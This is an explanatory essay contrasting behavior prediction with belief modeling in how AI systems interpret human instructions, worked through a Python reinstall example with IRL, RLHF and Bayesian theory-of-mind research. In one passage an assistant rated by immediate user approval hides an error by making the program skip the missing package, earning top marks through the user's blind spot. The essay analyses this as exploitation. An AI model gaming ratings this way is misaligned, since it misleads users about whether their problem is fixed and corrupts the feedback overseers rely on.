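# Behavior prediction and belief modeling: two ways for AI systems to interpret human instructions

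## What an instruction leaves unsaid

A person's instructions to an AI system rarely specify everything, so the system has to fill in the rest, which it can do in two broad ways. In behavior prediction, the system estimates what the person will do, say or approve in a situation, without separately representing what the person believes. In belief modeling, the system represents what the person believes separately from what is true and from what the person wants. The two methods usually lead to the same response, but the responses differ when the person is mistaken or cannot see everything that matters.

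*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of requests that rest on false beliefs, includes an example from programming. A user runs a Python program and gets a ModuleNotFoundError, which means Python cannot find a package (a bundle of ready-made code) that the program needs. The user asks an AI assistant to reinstall the package. The package is already on the machine, but the program is running in the wrong environment, and each environment is a separate setup with its own packages. Reinstalling puts the package back where it already was, so the error returns.

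### Words, goal, belief and state

A user tells an AI assistant to "reinstall the package" only because they want their program to run and believe the package is missing. The package is actually installed, but the wrong environment is active. The assistant directly receives only the user's words, not the user's goal, the user's belief or the actual state of the system.

The user's belief is reasonable given what they can see. The error message suggests that something is missing, and nothing on the screen points to a second environment. In Ruan and colleagues' account, the user observes only part of the actual state, interprets it using what they already know, and forms a belief that shapes the request. They call the result a belief-reality mismatch, meaning that the instruction rests on a false assumption.

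A request therefore reflects both a goal and a belief, and the assistant cannot separate the two from the words alone. A user with the same goal who knew about the second environment would have asked the assistant to switch to it. Someone who suspected that the package's files were damaged might have worded the original request exactly the same way, and reinstalling would be right for that user.

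Mistaken or incomplete requests seem to be common. Ruan and colleagues had software engineers read 100 real coding sessions between users and AI agents. In 47 of them, the opening instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both. In all 47 cases, following the instruction literally would have fallen short of the user's need. The engineers attributed 25 of these cases to the user's limited view of the project and another 17 to the user's preferences or past experience. The sample is small and contains only sessions of more than eight turns. This probably leaves out many quick requests that worked, so the share for coding requests in general may well be lower.

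### How three systems would respond

A literal executor does only what the instruction says. It runs the installer, correctly reports that the installation succeeded, and stops, even though the program still fails.

A behavior predictor's response depends on which behavior it was trained to predict. If it predicts the command that users type after seeing this error, and most users type the install command, it will produce the install command too, just as the literal executor does. If it predicts which reply the user will approve of on first reading, it will probably favor a quick, confident reinstallation, because that agrees with the user's own diagnosis. But a predictor trained on long help-forum threads, where people with this error end up thanking whoever told them to check their environment, might suggest checking the environment. It would reach the right answer from the pattern in its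 data, without representing anyone's belief. So behavior prediction does not always repeat the user's mistake, but it is most likely to when people give their approval before they learn how things turned out, or when they never learn.

A belief modeler infers what the user believes and wants from the request. Someone who asks for a reinstallation after this error most likely thinks the package is missing and wants the program to run. The system checks whether the package is missing, finds it in the other environment, and either switches the program to that environment or tells the user what it found. An assistant that inspected the machine and ignored the user's beliefs could also have fixed the error, but modeling the belief also explains why the user asked for a reinstallation instead. That explanation gives the system some guidance to keep the user's goal and drop the method they requested.

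*Belief-Aware VLM Model for Human-like Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction in research on recognizing human intentions, between methods that predict intent directly from observed features and cognitive models that include hidden beliefs. In practice the two approaches can overlap. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, note that the most natural way to predict an agent is to attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to it. They are writing about AI agents, but the point applies equally to people. A system trained only to predict behavior might therefore come to represent beliefs because doing so improves its predictions. By the definitions used here, that system would be modeling beliefs.

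### Misreading a person and exploiting one

A blind spot is something relevant that a person does not see, does not know or regularly misjudges. In the example, it is the active environment. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) discusses how AI systems could learn human values by asking people questions, and lists several reasons why the answers go wrong. People have biases and lack specialist knowledge, such as the medicine and law that may both be needed to judge whether an injury amounts to malpractice. Some questions also need more thought than anyone can give them in the time available.

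A system exploits a person when it does better by its own measure because of the person's blind spot, and the person gets less of what they want as a result. The measure could be a user's rating, a training reward or a count of closed support tickets. A misreading, by contrast, is only an error about what the person meant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives an example in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The user is worse off, but the assistant has gained nothing.

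In a variation on the reinstall example, the developers score the assistant by the rating the user gives right after the reply. The assistant edits the program so that it skips the missing package and prints no error. The part of the program that needed the package silently does nothing, but the user was judging the problem by the error message and gives top marks. A user who could see the edit and its effect would have given a low rating, so this is exploitation: the assistant's gain depends on the user's blind spot. A useful test for exploitation is whether the gain would disappear if the blind spot did.

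Whether a pointless reinstallation is only a misreading depends on when the user rates the assistant. If the user reruns the program first, the reinstallation earns a bad score, and the assistant has only misread the instruction. If the user rates first, the assistant's cheerful report of a successful installation earns a good score that someone who knew about the environments would not have given.

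None of this requires an intention to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that a system trained on human answers might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. The system's misleading replies could still exploit people's biases in complicated ways.

OpenAI has since rewritten its specification. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it argues that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. According to a passage of the new text quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that follows instructions only literally, or "optimizes for immediate approval", fails in the cases its users did not foresee. The passage also criticizes a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" for putting its own judgment in place of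 theirs. This second criticism is a warning for belief modelers, which can be wrong when they infer that a user has made a mistake. For example, refusing to reinstall would not help the user with the damaged files.

### Rewards, choices and inference

Research on both approaches shares several concepts, most of them from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains them with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is a number that scores the result, here 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time.

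In the reinstall example, the state includes where the package is installed and which environment is active, and the assistant's actions include reinstalling the package and switching environments. The developers choose the reward. They could give 1 when the program runs correctly, or they could use the user's rating, which, unlike the first option, depends on what the user can see.

To learn from people's choices, a system also needs an assumption about how those choices relate to what people value. Assuming perfect choice is too strict, because a single slip would then rule out the person's real goal. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in value. For an option a with value r(a),

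P(a) = exp(β · r(a)) / Σ exp(β · r(a′))

where the sum runs over all the available options a′. The number β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best. With two options worth 1 and 0, the better one gets chosen 50% of the time at β = 0, about 73% at β = 1 and about 99% at β = 5.

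*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) argues for this particular formula by starting from a person whose results, on average, fall short of the best possible result by no more than some margin. If we assume nothing further about the person, the probability distribution over their choices is the Boltzmann distribution, and a wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

However, the formula describes random errors, and the user's error is systematic. Judged by their true effects, switching environments is worth 1 and reinstalling the package is worth 0, so for any β above zero the formula predicts that the user will ask to switch more often than to reinstall. But a user who thinks the package is missing will ask to reinstall it nearly every time. Lowering β only moves the prediction toward equal odds. To predict this request, the formula has to use the value the user believes each action has.

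*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes this kind of substitution for people who are still learning what they like, replacing the true reward with their current estimate of it. *Human irrationality* (2021) likewise separates noise from systematic error. It uses β for the noise, and it can represent something like optimism by changing the model of what actions lead to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further, arguing that accurately inferring people's preferences and values requires richer models of limited rationality than the Boltzmann model.

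Bayes' rule is the tool for reasoning backward, from a request to the belief behind it. The probability of a belief after hearing the request is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability that someone with that belief would make the request:

P(belief | request) ∝ P(request | belief) · P(belief)

In an invented example, 60% of the users who see this error think the package is missing and 40% suspect the environment. In the first group 70% ask for a reinstallation, and in the second group 5% do. Multiplying gives 0.42 and 0.02, so a request raises the probability that the user thinks the package is missing from 60% to about 95% (0.42/0.44). Boltzmann rationality can supply the probability of a request given each belief (here 70% and 5%), once the system has some idea of the user's goal.

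### Training on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way of turning people's judgments into a reward for a language model. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

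Boltzmann's formula reappears in the middle step. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, when there are only two answers to compare it becomes what statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, usually with β fixed at 1. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

and training looks for the scores r that make the collected comparisons most likely. If raters regularly prefer answers that only look right, those answers get high scores, because the formula has no term for what the raters failed to see. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this danger as fitting the reward model to artifacts of bias, and proposes to vary β so that less reliable comparisons count for less.

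A reward model of this sort predicts which outputs people will rate highly, so it is an approval model and therefore a behavior predictor. The language model trained against it learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for the real objective. RLHF is now only one part of how developers train a model after its initial training on text. Another part uses rewards that a computer can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Such a reward would often be available for a broken Python program, but much of what people ask of an assistant can't be checked this way, so developers have to rely on human judgment instead.

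Which approach leads a system to benefit from people's mistakes, and under what conditions? An assistant that predicts the user's rating may be unable to tell a program that works from one that has merely stopped printing errors. An assistant that models the user's beliefs can tell them apart and can also work out that this user would not notice the difference. Which assistant is more likely to hide the error?

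## Predicting what people will do or say

Developers can build a behavior predictor with more or less structure. Imitation has the least, since the system copies the action a person would probably take. An approval model adds a score by predicting how highly a person will rate an output. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) adds a goal by looking for a reward that would explain the person's actions. None of the standard versions represents the person's beliefs separately, though IRL comes close.

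### Copying actions and predicting ratings

The simplest way to predict people is to collect examples of what they did and train a model to reproduce them. When the examples are actions, researchers call this behavior cloning. Each example pairs a situation s with the action a that someone took, and training raises the probability P(a | s) that the model gives to those actions. A base model, a language model that has only had its initial training on text, also imitates people, since it has learned to continue text the way they did.

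An AI system that imitates people only has to estimate how common a behavior is, not how good it is. This limits it to what people already do, which is a drawback for users who want help with something they can't do themselves.

An approval model can score replies that no person has written. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if 73% of raters prefer a confident reinstallation to a question about environments, the reinstallation will score about 1 point higher. That difference combines the effects of what the raters wanted, what they noticed and what they assumed about the machine. Combining them hardly matters for predicting the next rating, but it matters a great deal once a system chooses its replies to raise the score.

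### Inferring a reward from actions

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. They wanted to use the extracted reward to teach a machine a skill from an expert's example and to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. A basic difficulty they identified is that many reward functions make the same behavior optimal, including one that gives zero to everything. To choose among them, they proposed preferring a reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

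Real behavior is rarely optimal, however. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by giving every possible path, or sequence of states and actions, a probability:

P(path) = exp(reward(path)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the available paths. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole sequences instead of single choices. The formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy: of all the probability distributions that reproduce certain averages in the data, choose the one that otherwise commits to as little as possible.

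Their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The reward of a route was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. To find the weights, the algorithm starts with a guess, predicts which routes drivers would take with those weights, and compares them with the real routes. If the predicted routes use too much interstate, it lowers the weight on interstate miles. It keeps adjusting the weights until the average of each feature is the same for the predicted and real routes. The researchers then gave the algorithm the start and destination of 7,403 new trips. On average, its most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver actually drove, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

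Taxi drivers are a favorable case because they know the roads. A visitor might stay on the highway only because they don't know a quicker back street. The same algorithm would infer that the visitor dislikes back streets.

### Where the person's beliefs should go

Most current IRL methods, according to Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a later version called maximum causal entropy IRL, which also handles actions with uncertain results. In this version, the probability of an action rises exponentially with the soft Q-function Q(s, a), which measures how good action a is in state s once its later consequences count too:

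P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the available actions a′. The rationality parameter β has disappeared because the size of the rewards now does its job. The soft Bellman equation defines Q as the reward for the action plus the value of wherever it leads, averaged over the possible next states s′:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

R is the reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. V is the value of being in a state:

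V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

This is a smoothed maximum, which is why the equations have "soft" in their names. When one action is far better than the rest, V is almost equal to that action's Q.

The remaining term, T(s′ | s, a), is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. People choose actions based on what they expect to happen, so T should describe their expectations. But as Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, earlier IRL work used the true dynamics of the world for T. The state s is also the true state, even if the person can't see all of it.

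This makes IRL an intermediate case. Unlike imitation and approval models, it separates what the person wants (R) from how the world works (T), but it assumes that the person knows how the world works.

### How true beliefs lead to the wrong goal

In the reinstall example, suppose the user can ask the assistant either to reinstall the package or to switch environments. Before the request, the system assigns a 95% probability that the user wants the program to run and a 5% probability that they want a fresh install for its own sake, perhaps to test an installer. A user who knew the true state and wanted the program to run would say "reinstall" 2% of the time. One who wanted a fresh install would say it 90% of the time.

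These are invented numbers, but the equations can produce them. If a running program is worth 4 and nothing happens afterward, switching has a Q of 4 and reinstalling has a Q of 0. The probability of asking for a reinstallation is then 1 / (1 + exp(4)), or about 0.02. Bayes' rule combines the numbers:

Wants the program to run: 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019

Wants a fresh install: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

P(wants a fresh install | "reinstall") = 0.045 / (0.019 + 0.045) ≈ 0.70

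A single request has raised the probability of the wrong goal from 5% to about 70%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.02 is a mistake because it applies only to a user who knows that the package is already there. If the user's own expectations replace T, "reinstall" becomes the natural request for someone who wants the program to run. This is why some methods, including that of Wei and colleagues, infer the person's reward and beliefs about the world together.

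More data makes the mistake worse. Each request to reinstall multiplies the odds of the wrong goal by 0.9/0.02, or 45, so a second request after a similar error raises its probability to about 99%. Treating the user as less reliable only delays this. With β at 0.25 instead of 1, and the fresh install worth 2.2 to the user who wants it, the wrong goal's probability is about 11% after one request and about 79% after five.

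How much a wrong inferred goal matters depends on how it is used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using IRL to imitate people and using it to learn what they want. For imitation, a wrong reward is acceptable as long as it helps to reproduce the behavior. For example, a model that wrongly infers that a user likes fresh installs will still correctly predict that the user will ask for another one after the next such error. But an assistant that acted on this goal would keep reinstalling packages for someone who only wants a working program.

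In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the same two researchers conclude that a very mild mismatch between the assumed and actual link between a person's wants and actions can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. The standard models do not tolerate even slight errors in T. These worst-case results show that large errors are possible, but not how common they are. Reddy and colleagues produced the problem in a simulated grid world, where a simulated user acted sensibly given mistaken beliefs about what each move would do. Standard IRL failed to learn the user's rewards, but it learned accurate ones when the researchers gave it an estimate of the user's beliefs.

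### How well language models predict people

Language models can predict human choices without anyone writing down a reward or transition function. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the option that pays most on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94 with that option and 0.61 with what people chose. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to the human choices.

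Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models read which group of candies someone had picked and judged how strongly the pick suggested that the person liked one particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such picks had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. People doing this task treat others as almost perfectly rational, though they are less rational themselves. GPT-4o therefore interprets choices much as people do, which may be why its overly rational predictions can seem humanlike.

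In both tasks, the person choosing knew all the relevant facts, either the odds of each gamble or which candies were on offer. The errors come from how people weigh what they know, so these results don't show how well the models predict someone who is missing a fact. The models are also from 2024. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models still default to maximizing expected gains without explicit task instructions, though it tested the models' own choices, not their predictions of people.

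Liu and colleagues suspect that training on written examples may teach a model to act as the writers do, while training on ratings may teach it what raters expect. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) provides related evidence from 120 pairs of models. Each pair consists of a base model and an "aligned" version that the same developer had trained further, typically on written examples and then on human preferences. Both versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

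For each decision, the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to words such as "accept" and "reject". The base or aligned version won a comparison if its probabilities correlated better with people's decisions. After the researchers excluded pairs with unreliable probabilities and pairs in which neither version predicted well, base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. The wording of the prompt does not explain the gap, because base models still won five times as often as aligned ones when both received identical plain prompts. In a separate check on bargaining and negotiation, the researchers told the models to predict what a human would do, and base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons.

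The result reversed for simpler decisions. Aligned models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, they won the opening round by 61 to 32 but lost by 82 to 4 from the second round on. The extra training evidently improved predictions where people behave roughly as a textbook recommends and worsened them where people respond to what the other player has done, for example by retaliating.

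Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern with the formula for what RLHF aims at when it includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

P_new(x) ∝ P_base(x) · exp(r(x) / λ)

Here r(x) is the reward model's score for output x, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that after a betrayal 60% of people retaliate and 40% forgive, that the base model predicts these proportions correctly, and that raters' judgments lead the reward model to score forgiving one point higher. With λ at 0.5, the trained model gives retaliation a probability of only about 17%, even though 60% of people still retaliate, because training has shifted the model toward what people approve of.

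The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because the aligned versions had typically trained on written examples too. The human players also faced language models, not other people, though none of them knew this for certain. Using a large collection of behavioral data called Psych-201, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) similarly found that further training made models match human behavior less closely across model families, sizes and training objectives. This effect is larger in newer models, even as base models improve.

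Training a model on human choices produces better predictions, at least for familiar tasks. The best-known example is Centaur, from *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Its developers took a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained it on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. Training raised the average probability that a model with 0.6 billion parameters gave to a person's actual choice from about 48% to about 59% (a geometric mean across tasks). A model more than twenty times larger did only about one percentage point better.

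Such models might just be continuing patterns in a person's earlier choices. To check, Oh and Gobet blanked out the task content and the feedback but kept the choices. This removed about 76% of what the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance, so the models had also been relying on the tasks.

Behavior in new kinds of experiment was much harder to predict. On 18 experiments outside the training data, only three of the fourteen models beat an ordinary base model with 14 billion parameters. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found that Centaur performed near chance on a task in which players gather evidence before making a final choice. It did no better than comparable models without its training on human choices.

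### Behavior as short programs

Much everyday behavior is routine, and a system can predict a routine without inferring a reward. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) represent a person as a short computer program. One of their examples is a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A system can predict that the pedestrian will wait for the green light and then cross, even if it doesn't know where the pedestrian is heading.

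The ROTE system takes a short record of someone's actions and has a language model write many small Python programs that could have produced it. Each program picks one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the small remainder ε among the other actions, so a single mismatch does not rule out the program. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they explain the record, with a preference for shorter ones, and combines the predictions of the most probable programs.

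For the user with the Python error, such a program might predict that the user will install any package the error names as missing, and will install it again if the error comes back. This program could predict the user's commands very well, even though no part of it represents the user's belief that the package is missing.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on people moving through a simple grid world, following routines such as patrolling clockwise. It predicted their next actions about as accurately as human observers did, and better than behavior cloning or AutoToM, a system that infers beliefs and goals. The test favored ROTE's use of programs, because the researchers had asked the players to act out ten routines that began as programs. Human observers still predicted some of the routines better, including the goal-directed task of moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

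Jha and colleagues mention a philosophical view that a belief is a disposition to act. On that view, learning someone's program would amount to learning their beliefs. But the program for the Python user does not separate the user's belief from their goal, because someone testing an installer could follow exactly the same rule.

### The case for prediction

The best argument for behavior prediction is that anyone can check the predictions. Actions and ratings, unlike beliefs, leave a direct record, so a researcher can set some of them aside and see how well a model predicts them. Tests against thousands of real choices have already shown that GPT-4o overestimates how rational people are. Intuition would probably have missed this error, because people also overestimate one another's rationality.

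Prediction also scales, because people produce choices and ratings in large numbers and a system can learn from them without anyone labeling what each person believed. But in Oh and Gobet's largest model, each doubling of the training data improved predictions by less than the one before, and they conclude that more participants of the same kind would add little. Their models lacked a wider range of tasks.

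Finally, a predictor needs no theory of how beliefs and wants produce actions. Skalse and Abate note that a complete account of that relationship would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, so any simple version is bound to be wrong somewhere. Oh and Gobet cite one predictor, a neural network trained on about 13,000 risky choice problems, that captured regularities all 21 existing theories had missed. According to Jha and colleagues, methods that do infer goals and beliefs require heavy computation for each prediction, and people have to specify the possible goals and beliefs in advance.

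But accurate predictions are only weak evidence that a model has the user's goal right. In the reinstall example, a model in which the user wants a fresh install gives the actual request a probability of 0.9. A model in which the user wants a running program and knows the truth gives it 0.02. If these are the only two candidates, testing them against more of this user's requests will favor the wrong goal every time. The model with the right goal can score higher only if it also allows for the user being mistaken.

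## Inferring beliefs and goals together

A system can allow for a mistaken user by inferring the user's belief along with the goal. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to people. Bayesian theory of mind models this ability as a calculation of which combinations of belief and goal best explain what someone did or said.

### From mental states to actions and back

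The calculation starts with a prior, which gives each pair of a belief and a goal a probability before the person acts. A planner then works out what someone with each pair would probably do. The planner usually assumes Boltzmann rationality, but it values an action by what the person expects from it, which may differ from its true effect. Finally, Bayes' rule runs the planner in reverse, from the observed action to the pairs that could have produced it:

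P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) · P(belief, goal)

Standard IRL is the special case in which the prior gives no probability to false beliefs.

In the reinstall example, the prior for the goal is still 95% for a running program and 5% for a fresh install. Suppose that, whatever their goal, 80% of users think the package is missing and 20% know the environment is wrong. A user who wants the program to run says "reinstall" 70% of the time if they think the package is missing (the others might ask what the error means) and 2% of the time if they know the environment is wrong. A user who wants a fresh install says it 90% of the time in both cases.

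| Goal | Belief | Prior × chance of saying "reinstall" | Probability after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program runs | Package is missing | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.532 | 91.6% |
| Program runs | Environment is wrong | 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0038 | 0.7% |
| Fresh install | Package is missing | 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.036 | 6.2% |
| Fresh install | Environment is wrong | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 1.5% |

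The probability that the user's goal is to run the program is now about 92%, compared with 30% when the system assumed that the user knew the truth. The probability that the user thinks the package is missing has also risen, from 80% to about 98%.

This helps even when mistakes are uncommon. If only 20% of users thought the package was missing, the right goal would still get a probability of about 77%. If only 5% did, the right goal would get about 53%.

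The two inferences also depend on each other. If the user mentions that they are testing an installer, the system can conclude that they want a fresh install. They would have made the same request with either belief, so the request is no longer evidence about the belief, and the belief's probability returns to 80%.

The two models also predict different outcomes if the assistant tells the user about the second environment. The model that leaves the user's beliefs open gives a 9% chance that the user will still ask for a reinstallation, because most users wanted a running program and now know how to get one. The model that assumed the user already knew about the environment gives a 64% chance.

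### How people interpret a figure in a maze

Much of the evidence for Bayesian theory of mind comes from psychology experiments on whether people interpret actions in this way. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three possible goals, A, B and C. Whenever the animation paused, they rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the dot went around a wall even though a gap in it offered a shorter way to B. People then rated B less likely than when the wall had no gap, presumably because a dot heading for B would have used the shortcut.

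The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of four models. A model in which the dot could change its goal along the way had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, against 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. A model that allowed for a stop on the way to the final goal reached 0.93. But a simple rule based only on the dot's latest movement reached 0.96, because it gave the same answer as the planning models on most paths. The rule failed when the latest steps fitted A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the dot had avoided the gap, while the rule's predictions for the two were about equal.

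The simple rule did much worse when people had to predict something new. In another experiment, 23 people saw several of an agent's paths and predicted its route from a different starting point. The model that allowed for a stop along the way had a correlation of 0.96 with their predictions, compared with 0.54 for an extended version of the simple rule.

All these models assumed that the figure knew the whole maze, as standard IRL does. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption. In their scenario, a student leaves his office to get lunch from one of three food trucks, which serve Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. The campus has only two spots where trucks can park. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck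 and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

People who watched this concluded that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, even though that truck was not in the scene. A model that assumes the student has only true beliefs has trouble explaining the detour, because someone who knew what was behind the building would have had no reason to go there.

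To explain where beliefs come from, the full model adds what the person sees. For a single action, its formula is

P(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) · P(B₁ | P, B₀) · P(P | S) · P(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, P inside the brackets is what the person sees (the percept), and D is what the person wants. B₀ and B₁ are the person's beliefs before and after looking, and A is the action. Read from the right, the formula starts with a prior, followed by the probabilities of seeing something in that situation, updating the belief accordingly, and acting on the new belief. Similarly, for the Python user, the situation is a program in the wrong environment, the percept is an error message about a missing module, and the new belief is that the package is missing.

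Baker and colleagues had 16 people rate the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In a second task, 176 people learned which of three food carts someone preferred, but could not see where the carts were. They had to work out the carts' positions from the path the person took. The researchers compared the full model with two versions that each lacked one component and with a set of cues from the person's movements. These were the correlations with people's judgments:

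| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Beliefs always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Assuming true beliefs also made the inferences about desires worse, just as it led to the wrong goal being attributed to the Python user. The movement cues did as well as the full model on beliefs, even though they involve no planning. This was partly because the researchers fitted ten weights to the ratings. The cues' predictions also fell mostly into two clusters and missed finer differences. Still, the result is a warning that a system can predict judgments about beliefs from surface cues on one narrow task. For the hidden carts, the cues needed 48 new weights and still did much worse.

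These correlations measure agreement with human observers. They don't show whether the inferences were accurate, because the animated student had no real beliefs to check them against. Baker and colleagues think that people's inferences may be accurate when they watch someone walk toward food, because people probably do plan efficiently in that setting. They also suggest that people assume efficient planning even in areas where others plan badly, which fits the results of Liu and colleagues.

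### Learning from mistakes

When an action looks like a mistake, the system has to work out what kind of mistake it is. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) consider two sources of error, false beliefs and temptation. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient the person is. If k is 1 and delays are in days, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the discounted value of the $110 is $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the discounted values are about $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

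The simulated people walk through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. Beth, who has similar preferences, expects that she would give in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. A model that allows only for random errors would have to treat Alice's change of direction and Beth's detour as noise.

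But Beth's route also passes a noodle shop. If the shop is closed and she might not know it, perhaps she wanted noodles and went to the café only when she found the door locked. The method keeps both explanations. The more strongly Beth believes the shop is open, the more her route suggests that she likes noodles. If she knows it is closed, her route gives no evidence about whether she likes noodles.

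The method represents a person as a combination of initial beliefs, preferences, impatience, randomness and the ability to foresee temptation. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination given the person's observed actions. The method can infer that someone prefers an option they chose less often. In one test, the simulated person chose donuts twice and the café once. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, while a model without temptation inferred that they preferred donuts.

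Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations for routes like Alice's and Beth's. The participants had seen earlier trips that suggested the walker preferred the café, and they knew the walker had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. This supports the method as an account of how people explain one another's choices, at least in a familiar setting with few options.

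### Learning what someone thinks the controls do

A person can also be wrong about how their actions work. Reddy and colleagues developed inverse soft Q-learning, which estimates the person's own version of T, the transition term in the soft Bellman equation. The researchers first observe people on tasks with known rewards. Each task has its own Q-function, but all tasks share one T, because the person's ideas about the controls stay the same when the target changes.

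The algorithm looks for the Q-functions and the T that make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ −log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) · Σ δ(s, a)²

The first sum is small when the model gives a high probability to the actions people took. In the second, δ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. When δ is zero, Q is exactly what someone with those expectations and that reward would use. ρ sets the weight of the penalty for nonzero δ. Minimizing the two sums together favors a T under which the person's actions would have been sensible.

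Estimating T usually requires observing more than one task. Suppose someone who wants to reach a particular square keeps pressing "left". An estimate of T in which the person expects every button to lead straight to the target could explain this perfectly. With several targets, the same T has to explain the different actions the person takes to reach each one, which rules out many such estimates. The researchers can also restrict T to results that some available action could really produce, which suits cases where a person has merely confused the buttons.

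The method could in principle work without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that the right T was then usually too hard to learn. In their simulated grid world, a rival method that learned rewards and expectations together did better than random behavior but much worse than their method. For the Python user, this approach would mean watching them on jobs with an agreed purpose, learning what they think each command does, and then interpreting a new request.

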